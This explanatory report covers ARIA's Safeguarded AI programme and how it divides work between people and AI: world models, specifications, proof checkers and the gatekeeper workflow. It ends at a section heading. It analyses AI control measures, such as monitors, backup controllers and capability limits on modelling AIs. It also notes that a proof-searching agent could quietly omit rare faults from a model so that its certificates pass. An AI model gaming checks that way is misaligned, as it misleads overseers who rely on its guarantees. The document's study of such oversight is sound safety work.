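# Division of labour between humans and AI in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

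## The programme, its workflow and how both have changed

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that funds scientific and technical work it considers unlikely to happen without its help. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It aims to use mathematical proof to make AI systems, and the software and machines that AI designs, dependable enough for jobs where failure has serious consequences, such as balancing an electricity grid. Such proofs have always taken a great deal of expert labour. ARIA plans for AI to do most of that labour, while people decide what to prove and which assumptions to allow.

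The plan relies on AI to find proofs because a short, simple program can check them, so an engineer who uses a proof need not trust the AI that found it. People still judge whether a mathematical description of a grid matches the real one, and whether those who depend on the grid would accept a given risk of a blackout, because no program can check either. The programme has kept this division of labour through a change of director and a large change of plan, in which ARIA gave up funding specialised AI models of its own and moved its main demonstrations from physical systems to cybersecurity.

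### The aim in 2024

Each ARIA programme is led by a director on a fixed term, typically three years with a possible two-year extension. The director sets the technical goals, chooses whom to fund and cuts what is not working. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) traces this arrangement to the American ARPA agencies. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, led Safeguarded AI for almost three years. Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist from the start, had succeeded him by the end of April 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Each of them wrote a "programme thesis", ARIA's name for the document that sets out a programme's plan.

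The 2024 thesis starts from a complaint about how developers test AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, considers two common methods. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst outputs they can. Either method can reveal a problem. Neither gives much confidence when it reveals none, because users will later try prompts that the testers did not, or will build the model into larger software that calls it again and again. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family *I* of plausible starting conditions *C*:

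for every *C* in *I*, P(the course of events is unsafe, given *C*) ≤ *p*.

Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for the programme's first funding call, compares the programme's goal with the guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Few researchers were trying to provide such guarantees for AI, and Dalrymple attributed this to three beliefs: that nobody can state formally what safety means in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a statement would cost too much, and that businesses would buy ordinary AI anyway. He set up a separate part of the programme to challenge each belief. By the end of the programme, he hoped to show an AI system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

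Dalrymple also had a political aim. The thesis contains a simple game-theoretic model in which rival powers choose whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. Dalrymple supposed that most observers expected this route to need about 30 years of research and to earn about 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI. On those figures, nobody gains by agreeing. If the programme could persuade them that the route would take less than 15 years and earn more than 5%, agreement would become stable, because each player would do best by joining as long as the others did. Dalrymple presented these numbers as modelling assumptions, but they explain why a research funder cared about demonstrations with commercial value.

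### The basic terms, applied to a power grid

Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to dispatch power, which means deciding from minute to minute how much each generator and battery should supply. Dalrymple listed real-time dispatch as a candidate for an early demonstration, but the details that follow are illustrative.

A *world model* is a mathematical description of the system and surroundings in which an AI will act, including what is uncertain about them. It has a state space, the set of all conditions the grid could be in (the output of every generator, the load on every line, the charge in every battery), and a dynamics, the rules by which one condition leads to another. Dalrymple wanted models to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is described by a probability distribution, such as the one engineers can estimate for demand at six in the evening from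 past evenings. Knightian uncertainty applies to questions such as which cable a digger will cut next month, for which there may be no defensible probability. In that case the model gives only the range of possibilities, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

A *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome. For the grid, it might require that the controller has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of cutting off a hospital that would have kept its power had the controller done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing comes from Dalrymple's example, and it matters because storms cause blackouts whatever a controller does. Because the specification refers to a hospital, it makes sense only with a world model that contains one. Statements about a network's inputs and outputs alone can express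 some useful properties, such as resistance to slightly altered inputs, but they cannot express physical safety.

A *proof certificate* is data that lets a simple program confirm that a system meets its specification, given the world model. Similarly, the factors of a very large number can take years of computing to find, but anyone who has them can show with one multiplication that the number is not prime. The statements Dalrymple wanted to certify have the form "if condition *A* holds of the system at time *t*₀, then the probability that condition *B* holds at time *t*₁ lies within a stated range". For the grid, *A* might be that the frequency is within its limits at noon, and *B* that it is still within them at one o'clock.

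The *proof checker* is the small, trusted program that accepts or rejects a certificate, regardless of how an AI or a person produced it. Dalrymple wanted the checker itself to undergo *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers.

The last part is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold in practice but that the proof does not establish. For the grid, this includes the checker and the axioms it uses. It also includes the world model, which would describe a different grid if it left out the solar panels installed last year, and the specification, which may protect hospitals but omit patients on ventilators at home. Finally, the network that the checker examined must match the software that the operator runs. Dalrymple listed securing this match as a "stretch goal" for the programme's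 engineers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. She writes that these are what people most need to understand and audit.

### The gatekeeper workflow

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple called the goal a "gatekeeper". The summary for general readers describes this as an AI that understands the consequences of another AI agent's actions and lets that agent act only within agreed limits. The technical part describes it as a workflow, with jobs divided between people and specially adapted copies of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day). Applied to the grid, the workflow would run as follows.

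Grid engineers first build the world model with an AI assistant, which they supervise. The assistant extracts physical parameters from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers, proposes parts of the model and suggests corrections to faulty data. It also discusses components with the engineers in threads that resemble code review. Teams of people then audit the model, because every later step relies on it being right about what might happen.

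Next, the people who run the grid and those who depend on it have to decide what risks they will accept. Dalrymple gave social scientists the job of designing this process, in which an AI model would translate between the participants' words and the formal language of the specification. He included social scientists in the programme because he saw a danger that a method for making AI satisfy arbitrary specifications would work just as well for one written without the people it affects.

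Machine-learning engineers now produce the controller. They adapt a frontier model, for example by pruning it or by training a smaller network to imitate it, until they have a narrow network whose behaviour is easy to verify. They also train a backup controller, which balances the grid less efficiently but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations.

Another adapted model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. It submits a certificate to the checker, which accepts it or returns an error message or a counterexample, such as a sequence of demand surges that would overload a line. If the certificate is rejected, the AI tries again, and the engineers can add any counterexample to the controller's training data. Nobody has to read the proof. Dalrymple was unsure that exact proofs would always be feasible, and when he revised the thesis later in 2024,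 he also allowed estimates that converge on the correct value only as computation grows without limit. A guarantee based on such an estimate is weaker than a proven bound, though the 2024 plan calls both quantitative safety guarantees.

Once the guarantee exists, human reviewers study what has and has not been proved, look at sample runs and try to find faults, and groups of stakeholders decide whether to deploy the controller. If it is deployed, the controller dispatches power without human approval. Monitoring software compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm if the real grid departs from it. The backup takes over when the main controller's next action fails verification. If shortfalls appear, people write new specifications.

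People therefore act before deployment and between versions, but do not approve individual actions. Both theses present this as a benefit. Ammann describes AI working faster than a human team could in fields that now need "human-in-the-loop oversight at every step".

ARIA split its funding to match the parts of the workflow. It funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, mostly at universities, according to the projects page of its *Safeguarded AI*. It offered £14.2m for the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2025). Nine teams received grants to prepare applications in particular industries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The largest planned award, £18m or nearly a third of the budget, was for machine learning work to adapt frontier models to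 write world models, find proofs and become verifiable controllers. It was to go to a single UK non-profit with strict security and an independent-minded board, because Dalrymple thought that success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse.

### What changed between November 2025 and May 2026

ARIA cancelled the competition for the £18m award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected for its date. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations, so he was responding to a trend across four or five models. He now expected that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to produce. He told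 Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked whether they should stop, and the chief executive agreed.

The reasoning is strongest for modelling and proof search, which draw on the general coding and mathematical skills that AI companies were already improving. It is less clear that those companies' ordinary work would teach them to train controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple spoke of "many" of the capabilities without saying which ones he still expected to be missing.

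ARIA moved the £18m to the toolkit of languages, databases, checkers and interfaces that AI agents and people would share. It also widened the toolkit's purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents and handling less formal knowledge. Dalrymple wanted to release the toolkit as open source, partly so that AI companies could train their models on it. Proof checkers give stricter feedback than tests because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass a set of tests by a trick.

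ARIA next scaled back the applications work, announcing in an update on the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that it would not open the planned second phase to proposals. In that phase, a few of the nine teams' fields were to lead to working systems. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, with extensions possible for a few. The applications were originally meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than giving the public a general-purpose chat model. According to ARIA, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that the riskiest "dual-use" AI, the kind that helps attackers as readily as anyone else, might not become openly available. If anyone can obtain such a model, a safer way of deploying AI protects the people who choose it but does little about people who use the riskier model instead.

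Ammann's thesis of May 2026 completed the change. She gives two reasons, each concerning an assumption of the 2024 plan. First, frontier AI has advanced faster than Dalrymple expected when he wrote. Second, timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI-enabled harm instead of persuading governments and companies to restrict how they deploy AI. Ammann cites published measurements by METR and by Epoch AI, a research institute, for the first reason. The second is her judgement, given without supporting detail, and Dalrymple's interview of November 2025 deals only with pace. The 2024 model links the two assumptions, because an agreement to hold back is attractive only if the restricted route earns a reasonable share of what unrestricted AI would earn. Each jump in the ability of unrestricted models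 increases the earnings given up by holding back.

Cybersecurity became the first field of application because the need was urgent and progress could be fast. Dalrymple pointed out that feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical industries. Ammann argues that the need is urgent in an open letter, SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models have begun to find security flaws that decades of expert auditing missed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Attackers and defenders benefit about equally from better bug-finding, but defenders must also get each repair installed on running systems, which takes time. Proof could rule out whole classes of flaws before anyone attacks. The American defence research agency DARPA had shown this was possible in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017 under Kathleen Fisher,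 now ARIA's chief executive. Expert attackers failed to break the programme's verified flight software, which flew on a crewed helicopter and other craft. The obstacle was the amount of labour that verification required. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines. Ammann argues that AI can now supply that labour. ARIA has since awarded £22m to eight cybersecurity projects.

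Ammann still names energy among the fields the programme hopes to reach as its tools mature, and she leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027. For now, ARIA is spending its new application money on software and hardware security.

The programme renumbered its technical areas in May 2026, so the same label can mean different things in earlier and later documents. Before then, Technical Area 1 (TA1) was "scaffolding", TA2 was machine learning and TA3 was applications. Since then, TA1 has been "tooling", which continues the scaffolding work on a larger scale, and TA2 has been applications.

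### The division of labour in the two plans

The pivot changed the AI's role more than the human one. Under the 2024 plan, an organisation vetted by ARIA would have privately trained the models that did the work. Under the 2026 plan, teams use whatever models they can get, and a small group of people directs many agents working in parallel. ARIA therefore has no say in how most of the models it relies on are trained, and the proof checker compensates for this only where there is a proof to check. Ammann accepts that how much AI can usefully help people still depends on how reliable and well-aligned the models are, and she lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that they will remain steerable through 2030. What the programme verifies has also changed, from chiefly an AI controller in 2024 to chiefly what AI produces, such as code and chip designs, in 2026.

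The table compares the roles in Dalrymple's plan with those in Ammann's.

| Task | AI does (2024) | People do (2024) | AI does (2026) | People do (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Drafts it from data, drawings and papers | Domain experts supervise and correct | Agents develop it jointly with experts | Experts write and review alongside agents |
| Specification | Translates between ordinary and formal language | Stakeholders deliberate on acceptable risk | Helps turn informal intent into formal statements | Stakeholders set goals and acceptable risk |
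| System to verify | Frontier model becomes a narrow controller | One secure organisation runs the training | Agents write code, hardware designs and controllers | Small teams choose targets and steer |
| Proof | Searches for a certificate | Build and verify the checker | Many agents search in parallel | Keep the checker small and trustworthy |
| Audit | Discusses model components with reviewers | Audit models, review guarantees, look for faults | Tools bring up edge cases and hidden assumptions | Judge specifications and assumptions |
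| Approval | Supplies the quantitative guarantee | Stakeholder groups make go/no-go decisions | Supplies certificates that outsiders can check | Regulators and users decide whether to rely on them |
| Operation | Controller acts; monitor and backup guard it | Write new specifications after shortfalls | Verified system runs; monitor flags anomalies | Follow up anomalies and revise models |

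## World models: AI drafts and human experts audit

Every later step of ARIA's workflow relies on the world model, which AI drafts and experts audit.

### How a model gets written

In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple divided the drafting among several adapted copies of a frontier model. One would question scientists and expert users, another would read scientific papers, and another would work from data. Each would turn its findings into small proposed changes, called "patches", and the world model would grow as people accepted them.

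Some of the tasks are clerical, such as copying a transformer's rating from a drawing, while others need statistics. Suppose a drawing gives the electrical resistance of a line, but a month of measurements suggests the true value is slightly higher. The AI would correct the model by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting a probability distribution as evidence arrives. In large models the exact calculation can take too long, so Dalrymple suggested training neural networks to approximate it. The most ambitious task on his list was to conjecture a model from data alone. When he revised the thesis later in 2024, he allowed the AI to conjecture a distribution over models instead, so it could offer several explanations of the same data and give each a probability.

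In its April 2025 call for machine-learning proposals, ARIA wanted the finished model to be open to human audit, agree with current science and predict the effects of any relevant intervention. The last requirement rules out many ordinary forecasting tools. A network trained on past electricity demand may predict tomorrow's demand very well but be unable to predict what would happen if a controller switched generators in a way no operator had tried.

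Every patch goes through a version-control system, and people review each one. Software developers use these systems to record who changed what, compare versions and undo mistakes. For example, an AI might read a maintenance report and propose lowering the maximum load of a power line from 400 to 350 megawatts. The system stores the proposal beside the old value. An engineer can ask the AI for its evidence, then accept, edit or reject the change. In its February 2025 call for software teams, ARIA also asked for automatic checks that the parts of a model fit together, cryptography to prevent unnoticed changes to stored models, and permissions that control who may change what.

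Ordinary version control compares lines of text, which works badly when many agents edit a mathematical model at once. Ammann wants the system to compare the mathematical objects themselves. If one agent adds a generator and another lowers the capacity of the substation it feeds, each change may be fine alone, but together they may overload the substation. The system would report the broken constraint, while a text-based system might miss it because the agents had edited different lines. Abandoned branches would stay on record, so a reviewer could see which alternatives the agents had tried.

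ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals adds a requirement that a small change to a model should need only a small change to the proofs that depend on it. This would save work and encourage honesty, because a team that found a minor error would have a reason to leave it alone if each correction meant verifying the whole grid again.

### Why people have to audit the model

The 2024 argument for human audit starts with the specification, which refers to the world model whenever it concerns harm on the grid. A proof about the controller then has to assume that the model is true. Dalrymple therefore calls the world model a "root of trust", a computer security term for a component that all the other protections rely on.

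A proof checker cannot make up for a fault in the model. Suppose the model gives a power line a limit of 500 megawatts, but the real line overheats at 400. An AI could find a flawless proof that the load never exceeds 450, and the checker would accept it, but the line could still overheat. Since no program holds a true copy of the grid to compare with the model, Dalrymple concludes that teams of people must audit the model. The AI therefore has to write it in a language that the auditors can read and that is mathematically exact, so that the checker can use it too.

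The argument shows that the model needs some check other than the proof, but not that human reading is enough. Measurements can contradict a model that looked right on paper, and a second AI can search for mistakes in the first one's work. Dalrymple planned to use both, with people making the final judgement. He also admitted in a footnote that a fully transparent model can still contain bias that is hard to notice, in its numerical parameters or its overall structure, and gave a model of crime as an example.

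Omissions are harder still to catch, because a reviewer can correct a wrong limit for a line but has nothing to look at when the line itself is missing. Human audit also depends on whether experts understand formal statements as well as they think they do, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### The limit on the modelling AIs

In the 2024 thesis's diagram of the gatekeeper workflow, Dalrymple labelled the AIs that draft world models and specifications "scale limited to roughly human-level", a restriction that the main text barely discusses. He labelled the AI that searches for proofs and the AI that acts in the world "potentially strongly superhuman".

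He did not define "roughly human-level" or explain the limit, but a reason follows from the argument about trust. The checker can reject a bad proof however capable the AI that wrote it, but only people can reject a bad model, and they might miss a fault in one written by an AI far more capable than they are. Keeping the modelling AIs near human level would keep their drafts within the reviewers' ability to check. ARIA repeated the distinction in its machine-learning call of April 2025, which describes the modelling assistants as "(sub-)human-level". A much more advanced AI, too dangerous to deploy directly, would produce the controllers and proofs from inside a secure enclosure.

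Ammann's thesis of May 2026 contains no such limit. ARIA also lost its main means of imposing one when it cancelled the machine-learning award. Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of HASH, which leads the programme's research on human-AI interaction, wrote in May 2026 that ARIA no longer considers specially trained models necessary for using the toolkit. Teams can now pick commercial models for their ability. A team could still use a weaker model for modelling than for proofs, but Ammann does not ask for this.

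The limit has in effect lapsed. Ammann instead relies on tools that help people examine what the AI produces, for instance by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She writes that AI should be able to help a great deal without anyone having to trust it blindly. That is plausible for errors that a counterexample would expose. The tools offer less protection against omissions that they don't check for and reviewers don't think of, and a more capable AI could make an incomplete model more convincing.

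The risk grows if the same agents write the model and search for the proof. Leaving a rare fault out of the model usually makes the proof easier, so an agent trained to obtain accepted certificates would gain by leaving it out, even if nobody intended to reward that. The 2024 design gave the two jobs to different AIs. A team could now restore that separation by not letting its proof-searching agents edit the model, and the access controls that ARIA requested in 2025 would suit this purpose.

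### One language for many kinds of model

In computing, an *ontology* is a list of the kinds of thing that exist in a field and the relations between them. An ontology for a power grid might include generators, lines and batteries. If ARIA had built that list into its modelling language, people modelling an epidemic would have needed another language, and grid engineers would have been unable to model newly invented kinds of device. Dalrymple cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that the world is too complex for programmers to write down in advance how to think about it.

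ARIA therefore wants a *meta-ontology*, a general framework in which experts and AIs can write whatever ontologies they need. Ordinary differential equations are one of Dalrymple's examples. They let a modeller name any set of quantities, whether those describe generators or patients, and state how fast each one changes.

Modelling a power grid takes more than differential equations, because the grid's frequency drifts continuously but a circuit breaker is either open or closed, and lightning strikes at random. ARIA wants the language to cover many existing kinds of model, including Markov processes, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state, and Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving between places. Dalrymple wanted only one restriction on the state space, that it be σ-compact, meaning that a countable collection of compact pieces covers it.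 An infinite line is not compact, but it is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it. Under this restriction, a model can have infinitely many states, and a proof could still divide the space into manageable pieces.

The theory call puts more weight on how briefly the language can describe a system than on how much computing the description takes. This fits the division of labour, because people have to read the descriptions but can leave the calculation to computers. However, the language is meant to cover such a wide range of systems that some models written in it could be hard to read. ARIA wants it to be able to represent large language models, for example, and no expert could audit a world model containing one by reading it, even if the model had an exact mathematical meaning. An exact language is therefore not enough, and reviewers also have to refuse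 models whose parts they cannot understand.

The expected users have changed as well. In 2024, ARIA was designing languages for teams of people and, later, AI systems. Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users, and she wants programs and models stored as structured objects instead of text files. People would read text or diagrams that software generated from these objects. That software would join the trusted base, because if it dropped a term from an equation, an expert could approve one model while the checker used another.

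### Joining small models into large ones

Nobody could review a national grid as a single block of equations. ARIA's answer is composition, which means building a large model from small ones by fixed rules. The theory call describes several ways of joining them. A grid might have separate models for calm weather and for storms, with rules for switching between them. Two regional grids might run side by side, with both models required to give the same figure for the power flowing through the cable between them. One model's output can also be another's input, as when a model of turbine power uses a forecast of wind speed. The models may come from different sciences. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the pattern of demand for electricity.

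Composition makes auditing easier because specialists can each review the part they know, so an epidemiologist need not understand transformers. When someone changes a part, reviewers can concentrate on that part and its connections. ARIA also wants to be able to prove that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one, meaning that it allows every behaviour that the detailed one allows. Any limit on harm that holds for the simple model then holds for the detailed one, so agents could work with the simple model without losing the guarantee.

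Auditing is weakest at the connections between parts of a model. In *Collaborative modelling*, the Topos Institute, a research group that applies category theory to modelling, warns that composing systems is rarely as simple as composing functions, and that it becomes harder when many experts are involved. For example, two controllers may each damp swings in frequency when tested alone, but if signals between them arrive late, each may react to the other's last correction and make the swings larger. A reviewer who approved each controller separately would miss this problem.

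Participants in an ARIA workshop in December 2023 asked whether proofs about the parts could yield a proof about the whole, and Dalrymple listed this among the programme's open questions. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by the mathematicians Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on one version of the question. It concerns Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system settles into a stable state, and "assume-guarantee" reasoning, in which each part has to behave well provided that its neighbours do. Even with such theorems, someone has to check that the neighbours meet the assumptions. ARIA's case for composition rests on reasoning about the design, and it would be much stronger with measurements of how many errors reviewers miss as a composed model grows.

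### The theory projects and CatColab

ARIA set aside up to £3.5m for the first year of theory work. In the call, it asked each team to solve one problem that the final language might depend on, because specialists in different kinds of modelling often did not know one another's methods. ARIA lists projects on event structures as world models, led by Alex Kavvos at the University of Bristol, and on models that work at several scales, led by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex. In a second phase, a single lead author was to combine the results into a dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA compared its hopes for this document to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases.

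Under the 2025 schedule in the machine-learning call, the theory teams were to hand over the full definition in September 2026. In May 2026, Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aimed to deliver.

Myers leads a theory project at Topos Research UK that deals with the division of labour. According to ARIA's description, stakeholders, domain experts and "computer aides" would together design a model that people can understand and audit. The project uses category theory, which studies how things relate and combine without regard to what they are made of. Ammann also lists as further reading CatColab, a related website where people can already build models together. When Evan Patterson announced CatColab for the Topos Institute in October 2024, he said it should let people use modelling languages based on category theory without training in the subject.

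A CatColab user first chooses a "logic", the tool's name for a specialised modelling language, then builds a model in it. One example in the Topos Institute's *CatColab* is the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people. Its stock-flow diagram has three boxes, an arrow from S to I for infection, and an arrow from I to R for recovery. Another link shows that the rate of infection also depends on the number of people already infected.

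The Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) added a way to turn such diagrams into differential equations by a "mass-action" rule, which makes each flow proportional to the quantities that drive it. With β for the rate of infection and γ for the rate of recovery, the standard SIR equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 infected and 990 susceptible, with β at 0.0003 and γ at 0.1 per day. At first, about three people catch the disease and one recovers each day, so the number infected rises by about two a day. The three equations add up to zero, so the population stays at 1,000.

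A doctor can audit this model without reading the equations. The diagram has no arrow from R back to S, so in this model nobody who recovers can catch the disease again. If immunity fades, the doctor can add that arrow, and the software can add a matching term to the equations for S and R. The diagram also leaves out births, deaths and travellers, which may be acceptable for a two-week forecast but wrong for a ten-year one. CatColab keeps a model separate from its simulations and other analyses, so a reviewer can judge the assumptions without being swayed by a plausible graph.

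This is still a long way from an auditable model of a national grid. The Topos Institute lists composition among the features of future versions of CatColab. Patterson (2026) wrote in a design note, *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, that many scientific models, including systems of differential equations and stock-flow diagrams, do not fit usefully into CatColab's existing approach, which treats every model as a category. He proposed adding a simpler kind of model based on sets, which the epidemic example needs. The Topos Institute also describes CatColab as a tool for people working with other people, so CatColab demonstrates a readable modelling language but does not test whether experts can catch an AI's mistakes in models it drafts.

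### The objection that the world is too complicated

Andrew Dickson believes that no amount of auditing would make the models good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson criticises a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro and another by Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults. Their proofs did not cover the descent itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

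The gap is widest in biology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, artificially simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect one would require simulating the whole body over years. The data would be missing too. A multi-year Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection and says that the proposals it criticises require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

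Dickson also doubts that AI can do the drafting. He accepts that it will help with proofs, but he thinks the hardest work lies in modelling, where human experts have already spent millions of hours. He sees no reason why many AIs of roughly expert ability would transform the field, and he expects major help to come only with superintelligence, too late to be useful. Dickson wrote in August 2024, and frontier models have since improved faster than ARIA expected. That weakens his argument where the obstacle is labour, such as working through the thousands of documents that describe a grid, but it matters less where nobody has taken the necessary measurements.

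### Bounds in place of predictions

A model can support a guarantee without predicting exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could happen. ARIA had adopted this approach before Dickson wrote. Its theory teams were to "soundly over approximate" each field, in the words of ARIA's programme page, which means allowing for at least every behaviour of the real system and usually for more. The theory call asks for a class *M* of probabilistic models instead of a single one, and for a bound that holds across the class:

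for every model *m* in *M*, P(harm, according to *m*) ≤ *p*.

If some model in *M* describes the real grid well enough, the bound holds for the real grid, even though nobody knows which model that is.

Suppose a town loses power only if demand is very high on an evening when a certain cable is out of action. According to records, demand is that high on one evening in 1,000, but nobody knows how likely a digger is to cut the cable. An engineer could guess one evening in 500 and multiply, which gives a risk of one in 500,000 if the two events are independent. A model with Knightian uncertainty leaves the probability of a cut unspecified. It includes the possibility that the cable is always cut when demand is high, so the upper bound on the risk is one in 1,000. This bound is 500 times larger than the engineer's estimate, but it does not depend on a guessed probability. The drawback is that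 a useful controller may fail verification against a specification it would have met in practice, and if the range of possibilities in the model is wide enough, no controller will pass.

The method can handle ignorance about a quantity in the model, but not a danger that nobody included. Dickson's objection therefore still applies in a narrower form. Experts do not need to be able to simulate a system in every detail, but they must know it well enough to say what it cannot do. Grid engineers can often say this about a transformer, whereas biologists cannot say it about an unfamiliar virus.

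Some of the disagreement is about how much the advocates promised. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues gave narrow examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could meet that requirement by refusing a fixed list of sequences, without anyone having to simulate a body. But Dickson also quotes a passage from the same paper about keeping the risk of all harmful applications below a bound, and his objection applies fully to that goal.

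Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify existing ones. He added that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules, grounded in physics that people understand very well. Another commenter thought the grounding was much weaker, because engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take most of their figures from experiments, and build in large margins to suppress effects they cannot model. The commenter expected these gaps to defeat formal verification. But a large margin is a conservative bound, and engineers trust it because they have measured how large the unmodelled effects get. A world model can use the same margins wherever those measurements exist.

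A third commenter argued that a programmer can hope to prove that a program behaves as intended whatever attackers send to it, but that proving it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a model of all the other software it might reach. The cybersecurity work that ARIA now funds mostly involves the first, more tractable kind of proof, because it aims to protect particular components from attack.

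ARIA partly accepted Dickson's case in its choice of fields. For early demonstrations, Dalrymple wanted fields in which scientists already agree on the basics and the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts. His long-term ambition was not limited to such fields. The theory call describes an eventual composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. That model would have to include pandemics and human behaviour, where experts are least able to say what cannot happen.

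Ammann's plan begins with software, where Dickson also expects verification to be useful. For sciences in which the causes are uncertain, such as ecology and macroeconomics, she suggests that scientists may have to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness. This could help them find contradictions in their assumptions, but it could not by itself support a guarantee of safety, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

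## Specifications: people decide what counts as acceptable

In both ARIA theses, the people affected would decide how much danger a power grid's controller may add in exchange for cheaper electricity, and AI would help them reach that decision and write it down. Measuring the grid can show that a world model is wrong, but not how much danger is acceptable.

### The sample formula

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gives an example of a specification. It limits the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing:

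P(for some person *v*, Harmed(*v*, AI, *ω*) and not Harmed(*v*, nothing, *ω*)) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol *ω* stands for one possible outcome of everything uncertain, including the weather, the evening's demand and which cables fail. For each *ω*, a computer would run the world model once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. Both runs use the same *ω*, so any difference between them comes from the AI.

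Suppose engineers simulate 100,000 cases with the controller running, and someone is harmed in 30 of them. In 24 of those 30, everyone harmed would have been harmed anyway, so the formula excludes these cases. The remaining 6 cases give a rate of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁴, so the controller passes. If the limit applied to all harm, it would allow fewer than 10 cases, and the same controller would fail.

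The simulation only illustrates the arithmetic. With 6 cases in a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be 11 in 100,000, which is over the limit. A proven bound would remove that doubt, given the world model.

The formula has an exact meaning only after people have decided what its terms refer to.

| Term | What people have to decide | Possible answers for a grid |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Who counts | Customers only, or also repair crews and people in neighbouring countries |
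| Harmed | What harm is | Death and injury, or also long power cuts and lost income |
| nothing | What to compare the AI with | Generators left at their last setting, or human operators in control |
| 10⁻⁴ | How much risk to accept, and over what period | One in 10,000 per day, per year or per decade |

These choices can matter more than the quality of the controller. If one run of the model covers a year, a risk of 10⁻⁴ means one harmful case in 10,000 years. If a run covers a day, the same risk per run adds up to about 3.6% per year. The comparison with doing "nothing" matters just as much. If "nothing" means that nobody dispatches power at all, even a poor controller could pass, because a grid that nobody balances soon collapses and most people would come to harm anyway. Passing would be much harder if the controller were compared with the grid's present operators.

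The formula also counts a case with one victim the same as a case with a thousand, and it gives no credit for people the controller saves. If the controller cuts off one street to keep a town supplied, and someone on that street is harmed who would otherwise have been safe, the case counts against it. People who disagree with this way of counting would need a different formula as well as a different number.

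Dalrymple pointed to some alternatives when he revised the thesis later in 2024. He cited work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues on measuring how much harm an action does, and a decision rule based on regret, the gap between the result of a choice and the best result another choice would have given. ARIA's October 2024 call for social scientists suggests societal risk curves, which set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size and are already used by regulators for nuclear power and aviation. For example, a curve might allow an accident that kills at least one person once in 1,000 years, but one that kills at least a hundred only once in a million years. Ammann's 2026 thesis still gives the comparison with doing nothing as an example of what a specification could contain.

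### From a conversation to a formal draft

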